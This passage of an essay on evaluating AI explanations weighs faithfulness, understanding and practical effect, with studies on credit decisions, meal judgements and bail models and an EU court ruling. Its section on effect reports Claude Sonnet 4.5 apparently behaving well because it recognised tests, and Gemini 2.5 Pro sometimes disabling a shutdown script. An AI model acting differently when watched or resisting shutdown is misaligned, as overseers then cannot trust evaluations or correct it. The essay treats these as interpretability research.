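| Yes | Yes | No | The applicant waits, but the lender has replaced the network |
| Yes | No | Yes | An applicant reads "number of recent inquiries" and wrongly thinks a large salary would offset them, but stops applying elsewhere for six months and gets the loan |
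| Yes | No | No | The lender sends a printout of the weights, which the applicant can't read or use |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone who believes that a scanning program sorts the list relies on it to find the highest bid, and it does |
| No | Yes | No | Rules that hide a bail model's use of race match 98.2% of its decisions, and most law students who see them would put the model into use |
| No | No | Yes | An applicant reads "Your income is too low" and spends seven months finding a better job, by which time the inquiries have expired |
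| No | No | No | The applicant takes a second job, reapplies next month and gets another refusal |

All eight combinations of passing and failing the three tests seem possible, but the bail model's place in the table depends on how someone tests understanding. A student who applied the rules would predict the model's outputs very well, although nobody checked this. The same student would probably answer "Does the model use race?" incorrectly.

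*How do I fool you?* proves that an explanation can agree perfectly with a model and still mislead. Its example uses two numbers that are equal in every case in the data. The model approves a case if the second number is zero or more, so an explanation that mentions only the first number agrees with the model on all the data. A researcher can expose the explanation by changing one number and leaving the other alone. That method wouldn't show that "It sorts the list" is a false account of the scanning program, because the researcher would have to ask about the program's steps.

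Someone who believes a false explanation of a model can pass a test of understanding only if the test leaves out whatever the explanation gets wrong. Someone who doesn't believe the explanation could pass even if the test includes it. For example, a loan broker might know that a lender writes "Your income is too low" to everyone with many credit inquiries, and so learn from that false sentence that the inquiries were the real reason.

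The effect test has no such link to the other two, because the result of an action also depends on things outside the model.

### From understanding to effect

Researchers often have people predict a model's outputs because this is cheaper than a trial of real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether results from the prediction task forecast results from the decision trial.

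Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was correct for 18 of them. Its explanations either showed four photographs of meals that it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction experiment, 183 people learned the true answer and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's verdict with explanations.

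| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's verdict | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

Explanations did help with decisions. People were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its verdict alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The two kinds of explanation did about equally well overall, but people who saw similar meals caught more of the AI's errors, a difference that did not show up in the prediction scores.

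People who made real decisions preferred and trusted the AI with the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them worse at catching its errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to use, and that people making decisions could skip this effort and follow the AI's verdict, whereas people who had to predict the AI could not. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

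The finding about preferences is stronger than the one about prediction. Participants in the prediction experiment knew the true answers, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its verdicts correctly, but participants predicted only 64%. Nobody made predictions without explanations, so it isn't clear that either kind of explanation improved understanding of the AI. The experiment shows that decisions can differ in important ways even when prediction scores are equal, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when people do understand a model.

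Later work has found similar gaps. In AuditBench, some tools gave accurate clues about a model's hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent find it. Fok and Weld proposed in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, because an explanation can help without settling the answer. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong may help a doctor make better use of what they already know. The meal study suggests a further problem with the proposal. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake, such as beets listed as bacon, or churros with chocolate next to photographs of sweet potato fries, but only if people looked.

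Another, more basic reason for the gap is that someone who can predict every decision of the lender's network still doesn't know which applicants will repay. Predicting a model helps someone make a decision about the world only if they also have some idea of when the model is wrong. It helps more directly when they want to change the model's decision, as a refused applicant does.

### From plausibility to faithfulness

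People judge each other's explanations partly by how reasonable they sound, and researchers often judge AI explanations the same way. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

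In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to make false explanations as plausible as possible. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and most objected to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted.

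They also generated three sets of simple rules that imitated the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Match with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
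| Imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to attribute to group size. The instructions had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most students gave the presence or absence of race and gender as their reason, which would have been a sensible way to judge the model if the rules had been faithful.

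It failed because Lakkaraju and Bastani had excluded race and gender from two of the imitations before generating them. Their absence therefore carried no information about the model. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, including ones that separated defendants by race, and only one trusted the model.

Choosing an explanation method for its plausibility can cause the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a hospital chooses the method whose heatmaps best match the regions a radiologist would mark. It will get convincing heatmaps for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports evidence that choosing methods this way makes plausible explanations of wrong decisions more common. A strange-looking heatmap would have been most useful in these cases, because it might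 have made the radiologist look again.

Plausibility can be some evidence of faithfulness if nobody selected for it and there is independent reason to think the model works much as people do. But people usually want an explanation of a trained neural network partly to find out whether it works that way.

### From effect to faithfulness

A successful action is evidence for an explanation to the extent that the action would have failed if the explanation were false. In terms of odds:

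odds after success = odds before × P(success if true) / P(success if false)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model stores a certain fact in layer 6. An edit to that layer would work 95% of the time if the fact is there and 90% of the time if it is elsewhere. A successful edit then raises the probability that the fact is in layer 6 from 50% to only 51%. If the edit would work just 5% of the time when the fact is elsewhere, a successful edit raises the probability to 95%.

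The editing experiments were close to the first case, since edits worked at most layers regardless of where tracing had located the fact. Random heatmaps also improved people's judgements of hotel reviews. Researchers discovered both results only by trying alternatives that should have failed.

Orgad and colleagues recommend two checks that make success more informative. The part of the model named in an explanation should account for the behaviour better than other parts do, and changing it should not affect unrelated behaviour. Their example is a language model that sorts lists. If researchers have correctly identified the part that compares items, they should be able to alter it so that two particular items swap places, and few false explanations would let them produce exactly that result.

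Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, describes a harder case. Before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Researchers suspected that it behaved well because it recognised the tests. When they steered its activations away from this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

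The explanation predicts this result, but steering can also cause misbehaviour by disrupting the model. Several other steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours at issue. Perhaps the model still recognised the test without mentioning it, or perhaps recognition isn't the whole cause. This matters for the effect test too, because auditors want to know how the model behaves outside tests, and they can use the 8% figure for this only if steering removed the recognition without changing much else.

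Nanda and colleagues also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is good evidence against the idea that Gemini would resist shutdown whatever its instructions. But a model that preferred to finish its task and allowed shutdown only when firmly ordered to would also have complied, so the successful fix doesn't establish that confusion was the cause.

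Failure can be weak evidence as well, as when the lender replaces its network while the applicant waits.

### Which test should have priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now starts from practical problems and measures progress with proxy tasks. These are tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future models.

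The team's best argument is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear how a given error would affect anything people wanted to do. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that objective tasks help researchers avoid fooling themselves, but that even a true insight isn't necessarily useful.

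David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied with a story about Venetian glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were obviously valuable. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a better telescope, showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and got his salary doubled. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

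The story is also about faithfulness. Bau writes that most philosophers of the time dismissed the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun as a mere calculating trick. A calculating trick can make accurate and useful predictions about the planets even if the Earth doesn't really move. Jupiter's moons were evidence about whether it does.

Bau chose this success in hindsight, though, which weakens the story as an argument for curiosity. It doesn't show how many curious projects led nowhere. Galileo also wasn't looking at random. A reader pointed out that Galileo hoped to clarify a major dispute of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the essay.

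The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues answer Bau that they don't expect all research to be useful immediately, only that researchers should keep track of what it makes possible. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind also value curiosity, but recommend limiting free exploration to a set period (they aim for two weeks) and then testing a concrete prediction. They also describe a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that didn't fit this advice. Without a clear goal, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a pattern in the activations that might help protect models against jailbreaks. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks.

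In a sharper version of this argument, one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that planning for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress happens in small steps.

Researchers may also improve a metric and stop asking what they have learned. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by Yogesh, compares understanding and practical success to two scoreboards. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, but still have to outperform them on the chosen metric. Work that teaches people something about the model without doing so may then lose support. The paper's example is natural-language autoencoders, whose developers acknowledge that the describing model might infer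 things that the activation doesn't contain. A description could therefore help someone and still be false. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* largely supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more people optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from its goal.

Nanda and colleagues give the same warning. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a test but miss real deception. They recommend continually looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task without achieving the goal. They also point out that a proxy task can measure understanding, as auditing games do. This is a good answer to the claim that metrics and understanding must conflict, although auditing games need a known correct answer.

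Guo and colleagues give faithfulness the smallest role. Citing Páez, they call properties such as faithfulness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for improving human understanding, and they would rather measure what an explanation could contribute to a specified decision. The table of combinations supports them as long as understanding means predicting outputs. But some decisions depend on finding out what the model computes. A court deciding whether a bail model uses race needs a true answer, and an explanation whose rules conceal the model's use of race would lead the court to the wrong decision, however well those rules predicted the model's outputs.

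Faithfulness is also more valuable when the effect is hard to observe. For example, developers who retrain a model to prevent a rare disaster cannot easily check whether the retraining worked, so they have a greater need for evidence that the explanation behind it was true.

### A legal standard with several requirements

European law doesn't single out one of the tests. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and the court had to decide what that phrase means.

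Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, lets a person demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. On a natural reading, a simple rule that imitates a system's decisions but relies on different data would not meet this requirement. The rules that hid race in the bail experiment would therefore fail, even though they matched 98.2% of the model's decisions.

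The same paragraph requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, which concerns understanding. According to the CJEU's press release, it must also enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". The intended effect is therefore that the customer can properly challenge the decision, whether or not she gets the phone contract. Losing the challenge would not in itself show that the explanation was inadequate. But a true and clear explanation would fall short if it left out something she needed to contest the decision.

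These requirements can conflict. A counterfactual explanation, which the court suggested as an option, may be true and easy to follow, but it covers only part of the procedure. A customer who learns that a higher income would have reversed the decision doesn't learn what else counted against her.

She also can't check whether the explanation is true without information that the company may regard as a trade secret. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the judgment requires the company to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An authority with the right expertise could then compare the explanation with the system, even if the customer receives only a version she can follow.
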